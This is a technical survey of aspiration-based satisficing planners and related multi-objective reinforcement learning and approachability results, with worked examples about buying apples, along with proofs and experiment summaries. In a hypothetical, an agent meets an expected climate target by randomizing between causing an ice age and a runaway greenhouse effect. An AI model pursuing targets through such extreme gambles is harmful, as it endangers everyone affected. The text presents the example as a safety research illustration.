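Σ p(a) · 𝓔(a) ⊆ 𝓔.

After choosing a, it needs an aspiration set 𝓔(s′) inside V(s′) for each possible next state, such that

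Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ f(s, a, s′) + 𝓔(s′) ] ⊆ 𝓔(a).

If both inclusions hold at every step, the expected Total lies in the initial aspiration set, by the same induction as in the single-metric proof. The recursion for V and Q guarantees that suitable sets exist. The agent controls only the action probabilities p(a), while the environment fixes the probabilities of the next states.

This kind of target can also limit the probabilities of events. If a metric increases by 1 only when the episode ends in certain states, and otherwise stays at 0, its expected Total is the probability of ending in one of those states. With two such metrics, the aspiration set [0.95, 1] × [0, 0.01] requires the first event to have a probability of at least 95 percent and the second a probability of at most 1 percent.

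**Reference simplices.** The exact feasibility sets can have too many corners to compute. Every corner comes from a policy that picks a fixed action in each state, and the number of such policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Dima and colleagues therefore work with only d + 1 reference policies π₁, …, π_{d+1}. In each state, the expected future Totals of these policies are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. Each action has a similar simplex.

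The simplices lie inside the true feasibility sets and satisfy similar inclusions, so the agent can use them instead. However, the initial aspiration set must then intersect the starting state's simplex, not just its true feasibility set. Some choice of reference policies achieves this if the aspiration is feasible, because any point in the feasibility set is a weighted average of at most d + 1 corners, by Carathéodory's theorem.

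**From an action to the next state.** Any point e in an action's simplex is a weighted average of the corners, with unique weights w₁, …, w_{d+1} that add up to 1. The agent takes the same weighted average of the corners of the next state's simplex. For one metric, the weights are 1 − λ and λ, so this is the same as the rescaling rule.

In a version of the market trip with two metrics, apples and euros, the bus is free and reaches the market with probability 2/3. The market offers three apples for EUR 3, six apples for EUR 6, or six bruised apples for EUR 3. Three reference policies take the bus and each buy a different one of these. Their values are (3, 3), (6, 6) and (6, 3) at the market, and two thirds of those on boarding the bus, which gives (2, 2), (4, 4) and (4, 2). An aspiration of (3, 2.5) on boarding is the average of the three boarding values with weights ½, ¼ and ¼. Applying the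 same weights after the ride gives an aspiration of (4.5, 3.75) at the market, or (0, 0) if the bus fails. The expected aspiration after the ride is therefore 2/3 · (4.5, 3.75) = (3, 2.5), which equals the aspiration on boarding.

When the aspiration is a set, the agent applies the weights only to the set's centre and shifts the rest along with it, without changing its shape. This is because applying the weights to every point can produce sets whose average is larger than the original set. If the shifted copy sticks out of the next state's simplex, the agent shrinks it around its centre until it fits.

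Suppose that when the agent boards the bus, its aspiration set is 2.8 to 3.2 apples for EUR 2.30 to 2.70. If it reaches the market, a copy of the same size around (4.5, 3.75) fits into the simplex. If the bus fails, only (0, 0) is feasible, so the set shrinks to that point. The probability-weighted average of the two sets is a smaller rectangle around (3, 2.5), inside the original one. The agent only has to compute the set for the state it reaches.

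**From a state to an action.** With one metric, the agent balances an under-achieving action against an over-achieving one. With d metrics, it needs candidates on all sides of its target, and the corners of the state's simplex provide the directions:

1. Compute the centre x of the aspiration set.
2. For each corner, find the actions whose simplices meet the line segment from x to that corner, and pick one of them.
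3. Pick one further candidate a₀ freely from all actions.
4. For each candidate, shift the aspiration set towards its corner, shrinking it if necessary, until it fits into the action's simplex. For a₀, shift it towards the centre of that action's simplex.
5. Find probabilities for the d + 2 candidates such that the average of their aspiration sets lies inside the current one and a₀ is as likely as possible.
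6. Draw a candidate according to these probabilities, execute it and remember its aspiration set.

Step 5 is a linear program. It always has a solution because x lies inside the state's simplex, so the directions from x to the corners can cancel out. When weighted by suitable probabilities, the shifts add up to zero, and the average of the shifted sets stays inside the original set.

The agent can also shrink its sets on purpose. Smaller sets are easier to balance, so a₀ can get a higher probability, but they leave less room in later steps. Dima and colleagues suggest limiting the scaling factor to (1 − 1/T)^(1/d) when T steps remain, so that the set's volume declines evenly and the set ends as a point. In an example run with two metrics and ten steps on a five-by-five grid, the set shrank smoothly to a point inside the initial aspiration set.

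Shrinking also affects an agent whose goal is an expected Total of at least e. Its initial aspiration interval reaches up to the maximum, but in later states the interval may end below the maximum. The agent then avoids maximizing where a satisficer could still do so. Dima and colleagues also describe a variant that cuts off the protruding part of a set instead of shrinking the whole set. This preserves larger sets but makes their shapes more complicated at every step.

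The guarantee holds however the agent picks its candidates, so the agent can pick them in ways that make its behaviour safer. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for this. One is an action's "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future after that action (technically, the largest achievable Shannon entropy of the sequence of future states). Another is how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default policy, such as one learned from humans. They advise against strictly minimizing any of these criteria, since that would bring back the dangers of optimization, and suggest making actions with worse scores less likely instead. Criteria that look only one step ahead can also lead to more extreme actions later. Suppose an agent can harvest or eat up to six apples a day and should have 14 more after a week. If it always prefers the smallest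 change in its stock, it does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth, and has to harvest the maximum of six on each of the last two days.

### Computing time

Dima and colleagues prove bounds on the planner's computation time within an episode. If the aspiration set is a simplex, passing it from an action to the next state takes time of order d³L, and choosing an action takes time of order d⁴·|A|·L, where |A| is the number of actions and L is a precision parameter of the linear programs. Neither bound depends on the number of states. Before the episode, the planner computes the values of the reference policies by backward induction. For each policy, this takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

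They have no such proof for their search for reference policies, which starts with a feasible point x in the aspiration set and a random direction. The search uses backward induction to find a policy whose expected Total lies roughly in that direction from x. It then tries a new direction, the average of the directions from the points found so far back to x, and repeats this until those points surround x.

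Dima and colleagues conjecture that the expected number of attempts grows in proportion to d. They tested this in random tree-shaped environments with ten time steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action. For each d from 1 to 8, the average number of attempts over 1,000 simulations was below 2d + 1, which is the exact expected number if the policies' Totals lie in uniformly random directions around x. These environments are small and regular, so the result gives limited evidence about large tasks. The number of computational steps is fixed only once the planner has its reference policies.

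The search also depends on the units of measurement, because it compares angles. Switching from euros to cents may change the reference policies and therefore the behaviour, but the guarantee is the same for any suitable set of policies.

### Learning the values

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can try to estimate values from experience. Dumas (2023) attempted this in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, before the planners appeared. According to *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Dumas did the work during a final-year bachelor's internship at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, supervised by Heitzig.

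Dumas started from Q-learning, which estimates the expected return Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and corrects the estimate as rewards come in. The return is the sum of future rewards, possibly with less weight on later ones. A deep Q-network (DQN) stores the estimates in a neural network instead of a table. A standard agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but Dumas wanted an agent whose expected return equals a given aspiration.

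In the simplest variant, the agent mixes actions so that their average estimate always lies a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest to the highest. With λ = 1 it maximizes, and with λ = 0 it minimizes. Dumas reports that another intern proved the estimates converge for every λ. But λ does not determine the return in any uniform way. For example, if the agent reaches a rewarding state with probability λ and collects 20λ there on average, its expected return is 20λ², so λ = ½ gives 5, a quarter of the maximum.

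Dumas therefore also tried two ways of passing an aspiration from step to step. The "hard update" subtracts each reward from the aspiration. As in the bus example, this can leave the agent with an aspiration it can no longer meet. Dumas describes an agent with an aspiration of 10 that may receive 15 in its first step. If it does, it needs −5 from the rest of the episode, which is impossible. The agent's expected return is therefore 12.5 rather than 10. "Aspiration rescaling" is the planner's rule with learned values, and Dumas proves that it preserves the expected return if those values are exact.

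The experiments used neural networks in three small environments:

- a repeated bandit game, in which the agent chooses between several arms with noisy rewards
- a boat race on a grid, where entering an arrow tile in the right direction earns 3 and any other move costs 1
- an empty room, where the agent receives a reward only for reaching a goal square

Dumas scaled the rewards so that the best policy earns 1, and generally averaged results over ten training runs with 100 evaluations each. With a fixed λ, the return grew linearly with λ in the bandit game and roughly quadratically in the boat race. Growth also looked quadratic in the empty room, but the results were noisy and the return dropped at λ = 1, where even the ordinary DQN was unstable.

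Aspiration rescaling did worse than the hard update, despite its better theoretical guarantee. Dumas added a parameter that blends the two rules, and the errors were small only when the blend stayed close to the hard update. Rescaling likely did worse because it needs accurate values. A maximizer only has to rank the actions correctly, but rescaling also depends on how far apart their values are. The agent also has to learn three sets of estimates that depend on one another. Early in training the estimates were too low, so its estimates of what was feasible were wrong. As it explored less, it settled on a policy that missed the target.

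A final variant first trains two agents with fixed values of λ and uses their estimates as lower and upper bounds, so the user can then change the aspiration without retraining. In the bandit game and the boat race, both agents had settled on policies after 100,000 training steps, but their estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling matched the hard update. In the empty room this variant also performed poorly, perhaps because one agent mostly learned about staying in a corner and the other about reaching the goal, but Dumas did not test this explanation. The report calls the results promising for bandit games but concludes the method is not yet stable enough to replace a maximizing agent.

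The reference policies of Dima and colleagues may make learning easier, since an agent can learn their values separately from any aspiration. Dima and colleagues mention preliminary experiments with a single metric that suggest this is viable. There seems to be no published follow-up from 2025 or 2026 that learns to meet an aspiration for the expected Total. SatisfIA's project page lists reinforcement learning as a research area but reports no newer results.

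A related method, *R2L* (2025), adds the return still needed to the state description, much like a hard update, but its agent maximizes the probability of reaching a threshold. With a threshold of 2.5 apples, it would walk to the market and could buy either one pack or two. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) applies aspiration levels to learning from demonstrations, because people often settle for acceptable behaviour instead of the best.

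*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) is closer to the aspiration planner, because its agent is meant to choose an action whose expected return is near a requested target. It counts a target as feasible only if some action's value, assuming the best continuation afterwards, equals the target or comes arbitrarily close to it. In the market example, the values are 6 for walking, 4 for taking the bus and 0 for staying at home, so a target of 2.5 would be infeasible. The aspiration planner can meet that target by mixing actions and by buying fewer apples than it could.

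## Expected outcomes and realized outcomes

The aspiration planner controls the expected Total, but a user who runs the agent for one episode gets a single realized Total. If the target set is closed and convex, a policy whose realized Total is always in the set also has its expected Total in the set. The converse is false because a policy's expected Total can be in the set even if its realized Total never is.

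### From realized to expected satisfaction

Suppose a policy brings the Total into a closed convex set S with probability one. For any direction u, let h(u) again be the bound of the tightest half-space that contains S. Every point of S satisfies ⟨u, τ⟩ ≤ h(u), so the inequality also holds on average:

⟨u, E[τ]⟩ = E[⟨u, τ⟩] ≤ h(u).

This holds for every u, and a closed convex set contains exactly the points that satisfy all of these inequalities, so the expected Total lies in S.

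If the target is not convex, the expected outcome can fall outside it even when every realized outcome falls inside. For example, if the errand requires all oranges or all apples, an agent can toss a fair coin to decide which fruit to buy ten of. Every trip succeeds, but the expected Total is five of each, which the target excludes.

The implication also weakens if the policy succeeds only with probability 1 − δ. Let D be the largest distance from S at which a Total can end up. Then

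d(E[τ], S) ≤ E[d(τ, S)] ≤ δ · D.

The first inequality holds because, if every possible Total is replaced by its nearest point in S, the average of these points lies in S and differs from E[τ] by at most the average distance. A rare failure can push the expectation out of the set if it is expensive enough. For example, if an agent buys ten pieces of fruit for EUR 10 on 99 percent of its trips but pays EUR 110 on the rest, the expected cost is EUR 11, so the expected Total misses the errand's target by 0.01 · 100 = 1.

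### Why the converse fails

With a single metric, an agent can meet any feasible expected Total e by randomizing once, before the episode begins. It follows the maximizing policy with probability

p = (e − V⁻(s₀)) / (V⁺(s₀) − V⁻(s₀))

and the minimizing policy otherwise. Its expected Total is (1 − p) · V⁻(s₀) + p · V⁺(s₀) = e. With d metrics, the agent can similarly draw one of d + 1 reference policies at the start and follow it to the end.

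SatisfIA illustrates the danger of this method with an agent that must restore the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial state, measured by global mean temperature. The agent might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. With made-up numbers, suppose the agent can cool the planet by up to 10 degrees or warm it by up to 30, and must cool it by 1 degree. If it warms the planet by 30 degrees with probability 9/40 and otherwise cools it by 10 degrees, the expected change is −1 degree, as required.

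The agent could also toss a biased coin at every step to choose between an extreme upward and an extreme downward action. Some bias gives the right expected Total, because the expectation changes continuously with the bias. In a long episode the extremes may partly cancel, but every action is still extreme.

The market trip shows how widely policies can differ when all of them satisfy the same target in expectation. Let the target be 2 to 4 apples:

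| Policy | Possible Totals | Expected Total | Variance | Probability of 2 to 4 apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk and buy two packs with probability 5/12, otherwise stay at home | 0, 6 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 0 |
| Take the bus and, if it arrives in time, buy two packs with probability 1/4, otherwise one | 0, 3, 6 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 1/2 |
| Walk and buy one pack with probability 5/6, otherwise stay at home | 0, 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5/6 |
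| Walk and buy one pack | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is the mixture of the maximizing and minimizing policies, and it never hits the target. It has the largest variance (mean squared deviation from the expected Total) possible for Totals between 0 and 6 with a mean of 2.5. The next two rows are the planner's policies for an aspiration of 2.5.

The rule for passing on aspirations also affects the realized Total. For the agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and aspires to one in total, clipping and rescaling both give an expected Total of 1. But the agent always buys one apple under clipping, while under rescaling it buys 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

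The gap widens as the task gets longer. Over ten days with an aspiration of five apples, rescaling amounts to ten fair coin tosses, which give exactly five apples about 25 percent of the time. Clipping gives five every time. But clipping can only remove randomness that comes from the agent's own choices, not randomness in the environment, such as whether a bus arrives on time.

### Variance as an extra criterion

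Dima and colleagues suggest that the planner could use its freedom in choosing candidate actions to keep the variance of the Total small. The variance has a recursion of its own. Split the future Total into the next Delta f and the remainder τ′. Its squared length is

‖f + τ′‖² = ‖f‖² + 2⟨f, τ′⟩ + ‖τ′‖².

Write M(s, a) for the expected squared length of the future Total after action a, and M(s′) for the same quantity from the next state on. Taking expectations gives

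M(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ ‖f(s, a, s′)‖² + 2⟨f(s, a, s′), V(s′)⟩ + M(s′) ],

Var(s, a) = M(s, a) − ‖Q(s, a)‖².

Here V(s′) and Q(s, a) are the expected future Totals under the policy the agent will actually follow, including the aspirations it carries along.

In the bus example, if the agent reaches the market, it buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. The expected squared number of apples is then 3/4 · 9 + 1/4 · 36 = 15.75 at the market, and two thirds of that, 10.5, on boarding. Subtracting the squared mean, 2.5², gives the variance of 4.25 in the table.

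Using the recursion requires predicting how the agent will behave in later states. The basic algorithm only samples one action at a time, so Dima and colleagues describe a modified version that computes all the action probabilities. They also mention a short-sighted alternative, which favours actions whose aspirations are close to the current one. In the market example, this favours the bus, which leaves the aspiration at 2.5, even though mixing walking with staying at home has a much lower variance. Comparing the variances after each action is not enough either, because walking and staying at home both have zero variance, and all of the mixture's variance comes from the random choice between them.

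A small variance does not guarantee that the Total lies in the target set. Suppose an agent should spend between EUR 9 and EUR 11 on each trip. One policy spends EUR 8.90 or EUR 11.10 with equal probability, so its variance is 1.21 and it always misses the target. Another spends EUR 10 on 98 percent of trips, and EUR 0 or EUR 20 on 1 percent each. Its variance is 2, but it hits the target 98 percent of the time.

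Chebyshev's inequality does give a guarantee if the expected Total lies well inside the target. If S contains all points closer than r to E[τ], then

P(τ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − Var(τ)/r².

For a target of 2 to 4 apples and an expected Total of 3, a variance of at most 0.05 is enough for a 95 percent probability that the realized Total meets the target. But the planner may place the expected Total on the boundary of the target set, where there is no margin r around it. The errand's target has no interior, because one extra orange always puts the Total outside it. The variance also depends on the units. If the agent counts cents instead of euros, the cost contributes more to the variance than the fruit does.

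### Aspiring to a probability

The planner can directly control the probability of a realized outcome if that probability is itself an expected Total. As the previous section explained, this works for events that depend only on the terminal state, but whether the Total lies in S usually depends on more than that. For example, an agent that returns home with three apples may be in the same terminal state as one that returns with six.

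The solution is to add the running Total x, the sum of all Deltas so far, to the state. The episode starts in (s₀, 0), and a transition from s to s′ under action a becomes

(s, x) → (s′, x + f(s, a, s′)),

with the same probability as before. A new metric increases by 1 when the agent reaches a terminal state with x in S, and otherwise stays at 0. Its expected Total is exactly P(τ ∈ S).

The enlarged environment is still finite and never returns to an earlier state, so the planner's theorem applies to it. With the aspiration set [α, 1] for the new metric, the planner guarantees

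P(τ ∈ S) ≥ α,

provided this is feasible. The original target S no longer has to be convex, because only the interval [α, 1] serves as an aspiration set. The agent can therefore aspire to bring home all oranges or all apples with a probability of at least 95 percent.

Backward induction shows which probabilities are feasible. Let W(s, x) be the highest probability of ending in S from state s with running Total x. At a terminal state, W(s, x) is 1 if x lies in S and 0 otherwise. At all other states,

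W(s, x) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′, x + f(s, a, s′)).

The best achievable probability is α* = W(s₀, 0), and the aspiration [α, 1] is feasible exactly when α ≤ α*. In the market example with a target of 2 to 4 apples, α* = 1. If the agent can only take the bus, α* drops to 2/3, although the agent can still meet an expected Total of 2.5 exactly. In the one-round coin-matching game, α* = 0.

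The choice of α also affects safety. If α = α*, the agent has to maximize the probability of success, and the freedom that distinguishes an aspiration planner from a maximizer largely disappears. A lower α leaves more freedom but does not limit how bad the failures are. An agent with α = 0.9 may aim for the target with probability 0.9 and otherwise cause an ice age, because the new metric counts all misses alike. The user can limit especially bad outcomes by adding another metric, such as a probability of at most 0.001 that the temperature changes by more than 3 degrees. The original metrics can also stay in the aspiration set, but then it must be possible to meet all the requirements together.

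The main drawback of including running Totals in the state is that it adds many states, which lengthens the backward induction before the episode. If a metric changes by a whole number between 0 and 6 on each of seven days, its running Total can take 43 values. With three such metrics, there are up to 43³ = 79,507 combinations for every original state. If the Deltas are arbitrary real numbers, almost every history may produce a different running Total, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

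### Two ways to apply a utility function

Researchers in multi-objective planning draw a closely related distinction. They describe what the user wants by a utility function u, which turns a vector of results into a single number. An agent can then maximize one of two quantities:

- the utility of the expected return, u(E[τ]), also known as scalarised expected returns (SER)
- the expected utility of the return, E[u(τ)], also known as expected scalarised returns (ESR)

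If u is linear, u(E[τ]) equals E[u(τ)]. Now let u(x) be 1 for x in the target set S and 0 elsewhere. Then, by definition, u(E[τ]) is 1 exactly when the policy meets the target in expectation, and E[u(τ)] is the probability that the realized outcome is in S.

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, give an example in which an agent has to gather fish and firewood for a feast. Grilling one fish takes two units of wood, and the utility is the number of fish the agent can grill. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start and then gathers only fish or only wood. On average it has some of both, so the utility of its expected return is satisfactory. But it can never grill any fish, so its expected utility is 0. This policy fails for the same reason as the mixture of maximizing and minimizing.

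The right quantity depends on how people use the results. Roijers and colleagues recommend the utility of the expected return when the agent runs the policy many times and the user cares about the average, as a mining company might with its output of several resources. They recommend the expected utility for a patient who undergoes a treatment once. But someone who repeats an activity may still care about each occasion. A commuter whose journey is fast on some days and miserable on others may be unhappy even if the average journey is acceptable. By the same reasoning, satisfaction in expectation suits a household that buys apples every week and stores the surplus, but not a cook who needs ten apples tonight.

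Both demands can arise in the same task. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) consider a company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose on one day can cause immediate harm, and the total over a month or a moderate average over years can cause other kinds of harm. They apply a utility function to each step separately for the daily dose, and associate the monthly total with expected utility and the long-term average with the utility of the expected return. In their numerical example, with 30-day episodes, each criterion leads to a different policy, and considering all three together leads to a fourth. They conclude that existing methods leave a gap because they optimize for only one timescale at a time.

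An aspiration set can express such demands together if the user states them as limits. One metric can record a worker's dose, with a limit on its expected monthly Total. Another can record whether the realized monthly dose exceeds a threshold, and a third whether any daily dose does. The last two metrics need extra information in the state. The planner only keeps the expectations within bounds, so it does not solve the optimization problem of Mertens and colleagues.

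### Methods that track the running return

In the fish example, the best action depends on what the agent has already caught. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent that is still at the river with five steps left. It should leave to collect wood if it has two fish, but keep fishing for another step or two if it has none. In their experiments on this task, agents that could consider past rewards when choosing actions performed much better than agents that could not.

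*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning method built on this idea. The method adds a "stock" to the state. In tasks without discounting, the stock is an initial value plus all rewards so far. For each state and stock, the method computes the whole probability distribution of future returns instead of only its mean. It works backwards from the end, picking the actions whose resulting distributions score best.

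To collect exactly three apples, an agent starts with a stock of −3 and minimizes the expected distance of its final stock from zero. The same agent collects two apples if it starts with −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that, in tasks with a fixed maximum length and no discounting, this method can optimize the expected value of any utility function, and therefore the probability of landing in a target set.

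The method also applies to constraints that should hold with probability one. If the return should lie between two bounds, the agent minimizes the return's expected distance from that interval, E[d(τ, S)]. This expected distance is zero exactly when the return lies in the interval with probability one. If no policy can achieve that, minimizing the expected distance may differ from maximizing the probability of success. For example, a policy that always misses by one apple has an expected distance of 1 but never succeeds, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time and otherwise misses by 100 apples has an expected distance of 10.

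Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the idea with a neural network that receives the stock as an additional input. In the Atari game Pong, they could get a single trained agent to achieve various specific scores within a range by changing the initial stock. An agent can therefore learn to aim at particular realized returns in a fairly complex environment. Unlike the aspiration planner, this agent still optimizes, since it tries to get as close to the requested score as possible.

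Ordinary planning methods can also handle expected utilities if the state includes the running return. *AETDICE* (2026) does this by rewarding each action for the change it makes to the utility of the running return. If the utility starts at zero, these changes add up to the utility of the final return.

The size of the enlarged state space remains a problem. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, reduce it by rounding the running return down to multiples of a step size ρ. For n states, |A| actions, T steps and d kinds of reward, their planner takes time of order

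n² · |A| · (T/ρ)^d.

For any chosen ε, its policy achieves an expected utility within ε of the best if ρ is small enough. The proof requires that small changes in the return cause only small changes in utility. A utility function that jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of a target set does not meet this condition.

A smoother function gives a slightly weaker guarantee. For a tolerance κ > 0, define

w(x) = max { 0, 1 − d(x, S)/κ }.

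This function is 1 inside S and falls to 0 at distance κ. Because w is never smaller than the original function, the best achievable value of E[w(τ)] is at least α*. Because w is at most 1 and vanishes at distance κ or more, P(d(τ, S) < κ) is at least E[w(τ)]. A policy within ε of the optimum therefore satisfies

P(d(τ, S) < κ) ≥ α* − ε.

This bound follows from Peng and colleagues' theorem, although they do not discuss target sets. A smaller tolerance requires finer rounding, so halving κ multiplies their bound on the computing time by 2^d.

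In one experiment, a taxi has 100 steps to serve several queues of passengers on a 15-by-15 grid, and each queue has its own reward. The taxi should balance the queues, for instance by maximizing the geometric mean of their rewards. With two queues, the planner scored about 7.6 on this measure, against 6.4 for the best of four other methods. With five queues, it scored 2.3, the best alternative scored 1.2, and the other three scored 0.

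The planner did not score highest in every comparison. When the measure was the reward of the worst-served queue, it scored 3.0 with two queues, while a method that switched between policies for individual queues scored 4.1, so the planner's policy was not optimal in that case. Peng and colleagues used a coarser step size than their guarantee requires. Their test environments contain no randomness, and the planner picks a fixed action for each combination of state, running return and remaining time. Its expected and realized returns are therefore the same, so the results do not show how well the method controls realized outcomes when they depend on chance.

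An agent whose actions depend on the running return also has to know that return while it acts. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) states this requirement in its title. The basic aspiration planner doesn't need the running return, because it updates its aspiration from the next state alone. If each Delta is a known function of the transition, as Dima and colleagues assume, an agent that aspires to a probability can calculate the running Total itself. But it has to keep counting the apples if they can also spoil or go missing without any change in the observed state.

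## What a long-run guarantee says after finitely many steps

Approachability describes the limit of infinitely many rounds, but every episode ends after finitely many. After T rounds, Blackwell's strategy still keeps the expected distance between the average payoff and an approachable convex set S to at most 2L/√T, where L is the length of the longest payoff vector.

When L = 1, the bound after one round is 2. This is uninformative, because the average payoff and some point of any approachable set both have length at most 1, so they are never more than 2 apart. The bound is 0.63 after 10 rounds, 0.2 after 100 and 0.05 after 1,600. In general, it falls to ε after 4L²/ε² rounds, so halving ε quadruples the number of rounds.

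In his survey, Perchet halves the bound for convex cones, which are convex sets that contain every positive multiple of their members, such as the non-positive quadrant in the bit-guessing game. The bound still shrinks only like 1/√T.

### From the average to the total

The sum of the first T payoffs is T times their average. Its distance from the scaled set T·S is therefore T times the distance of the average from S, and the bound becomes

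T · 2L/√T = 2L√T.

For L = 1, the bound on the total is 20 after 100 rounds and 200 after 10,000, so it rises even though the bound on the average falls.

Suppose an agent pays between EUR 0 and EUR 1 per round and can approach an average cost of at most EUR 0.50. After 100 rounds, the bound allows an expected overspend of EUR 20 on a budget of EUR 50. After 10,000 rounds, it allows EUR 200 on a budget of EUR 5,000. The allowed overspend falls from 40 to 4 percent of the budget, but it grows tenfold in euros, so the longer task is riskier if the agent has a fixed overdraft limit of EUR 50.

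The target of an episode is usually a set of acceptable Totals, and such a target doesn't grow with the number of steps. If the Total has to end up within w of some point, the average has to end up within w/T of that point divided by T. Blackwell's bound is this small only if w is at least 2L√T, and even then it only limits the expected distance. For a high probability of success, one can use the bound on the squared distance, E[D(T)²] ≤ 4L²/T, which gives

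P( the total misses T·S by w or more ) ≤ 4L²T/w².

If L = 1 and T = 100, the tolerance w must be almost 90 to bring the right-hand side down to 5 percent, even though the total cannot be longer than 100.

More rounds do help if they divide the same task into smaller steps. When each of the T payoff vectors has length at most L/T, their total has length at most L, and Blackwell's strategy brings that total within 2L/√T of S in expectation. The guarantee for averages therefore carries over to the Total of an episode with many tiny steps, but not to one with many full-sized steps.

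These are upper bounds, and an agent can do better in some games. In the diagonal game, an agent that repeats the opponent's last number always keeps the total within 1/√2 of the diagonal.

### Matching coins many times

The coin-matching game is less kind. When the agent tosses a fair coin in every round, the total is 0 if exactly half the rounds match, which for even T has probability

C(T, T/2) / 2^T ≈ √(2/(πT)),

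where C(T, T/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the T rounds. The expected absolute value of the average happens to be exactly the same number:

| Rounds | Bound 2/√T | Expected absolute average | Expected absolute total | Probability that the total is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.246 | 2.5 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 8.0 | 0.080 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 31.9 | 0.020 |

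As T grows, the average converges to the target, but the probability of meeting the target exactly goes to zero. For odd T, that probability is always zero. The expected total is 0 for every T, so the target is always met exactly in expectation.

Allowing the total to miss zero by a fixed amount only delays the problem. After 100 rounds, the average is within 0.05 of zero exactly when the total is within 5 of zero, which has a probability of 38 percent. After 1,600 rounds, the probability of staying within these tolerances is about 96 percent for the average but only 10 percent for the total.

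If the opponent also tosses a fair coin, no strategy can change the distribution of the total payoff, because each payoff is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, whatever the agent does. This holds even if the agent knows T and counts its wins and losses.

### Knowing when play will end

For other targets, knowing the number of rounds makes a real difference. The coin-matching agent doesn't need to know when the game ends, and neither does Blackwell's strategy. A set is weakly approachable if the agent can get close to it at the end of any sufficiently long game whose length it knows beforehand. Perchet (2011), in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, puts the two definitions side by side. In terms of the expected distance, with σ for the agent's strategy and ω for the opponent's, they are

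uniformly approachable: ∀ε ∃σ ∃T₀ ∀ω ∀T ≥ T₀ : E[d(r̄(T), S)] ≤ ε,

weakly approachable: ∀ε ∃T₀ ∀T ≥ T₀ ∃σ ∀ω : E[d(r̄(T), S)] ≤ ε.

In the first line, the agent picks its strategy before anyone fixes T, so the same strategy has to work at every late stage. In the second, it may pick a different strategy for each T, and the average may be anywhere before the final round. (The first line lets the strategy depend on ε, unlike the definition in the opening section. Perchet's survey explains that this makes no difference to which sets are approachable.)

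Weak approachability is the closer match to an episode, because an episode has a known end and only the result at that end counts. But it still guarantees only that the average will be close to the target, and only in long games.

Blackwell found a set that is weakly but not uniformly approachable. One can picture his game as a market stall. Each day the agent opens the stall or keeps it closed, and the opponent sends a customer or doesn't. The payoff vector records whether the stall was open and whether it made a sale:

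| | No customer | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Open | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Closed | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The average payoff (x, y) then consists of the share of days on which the stall was open and the share of days with a sale. The target has two separate parts:

S = {(½, y) : 0 ≤ y ≤ ¼} ∪ {(1, y) : ¼ ≤ y ≤ 1}.

The agent should either open on half of all days and make sales on at most a quarter of them, or open every day and make sales on at least a quarter.

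If the agent knows that the game lasts 2N days, it can meet this target exactly. It opens on the first N days and counts the sales. If it made a sale on at least half of those days, it stays open, so x = 1 and y is at least ¼. Otherwise it closes for good, so x = ½ and y is below ¼. For example, in a 100-day game, an agent that makes 30 sales in the first 50 days stays open and ends with x = 1 and y at least 0.3. If it makes only 20, it closes and ends at (0.5, 0.2). When the number of days is odd, the agent may miss the target by an amount that shrinks like one over the number of days. The set is therefore weakly approachable.

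Now suppose the agent doesn't know when the game ends and tries to keep the average within 0.1 of the target from some day on. The two parts are ½ apart, and a single late day barely moves the average, so the average would have to stay near the same part for ever. The opponent can prevent this:

- If the average is near the part with x = ½, the opponent sends a customer every day. Each new payoff is then (1, 1) or (0, 0), which pulls the average towards the line x = y. That line is about 0.18 away from this part of the target.
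- If the average is near the part with x = 1, the opponent sends nobody. The share of days with a sale then drops towards zero, but this part requires at least a quarter.

To get from one part of the target set to the other, the average has to cross the gap between them, and when it is halfway across, it is at least ¼ away from the set. The agent therefore cannot approach the set uniformly.

The opponent cannot exclude the set either. The agent can play its strategy for a known horizon, then start again with a horizon so much longer that the earlier days hardly count. If it keeps doing this, the average comes arbitrarily close to the target at the ends of these periods. A convex set is always either approachable by the agent or excludable by the opponent, but this set is neither.

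### Vieille's theorem

Vieille proved Blackwell's conjecture that, when the length of the game is known, every closed set S is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable. S is weakly excludable if, for some δ > 0, the opponent can weakly approach the set of points at least δ away from S.

The proof turns the repeated game into a game in continuous time (a differential game). Let the whole game last from time 0 to time 1, so that each of n rounds takes 1/n. The players choose mixed actions p(t) and q(t) at every moment, and the accumulated payoff G starts at 0 and changes at the rate

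G′(t) = r(p(t), q(t)).

At time 1, G equals the average payoff. The agent tries to minimize the final distance d(G(1), S), and the opponent tries to maximize it. Vieille's argument uses the fact that this game has a value v. Up to arbitrarily small errors, the agent can keep the final distance to at most v, and the opponent can keep it to at least v. A repeated game with many rounds closely approximates the differential game, so the distance under optimal play in n rounds tends to v as n grows. The set S is therefore weakly approachable if v = 0, and the opponent can weakly exclude it if v > 0.

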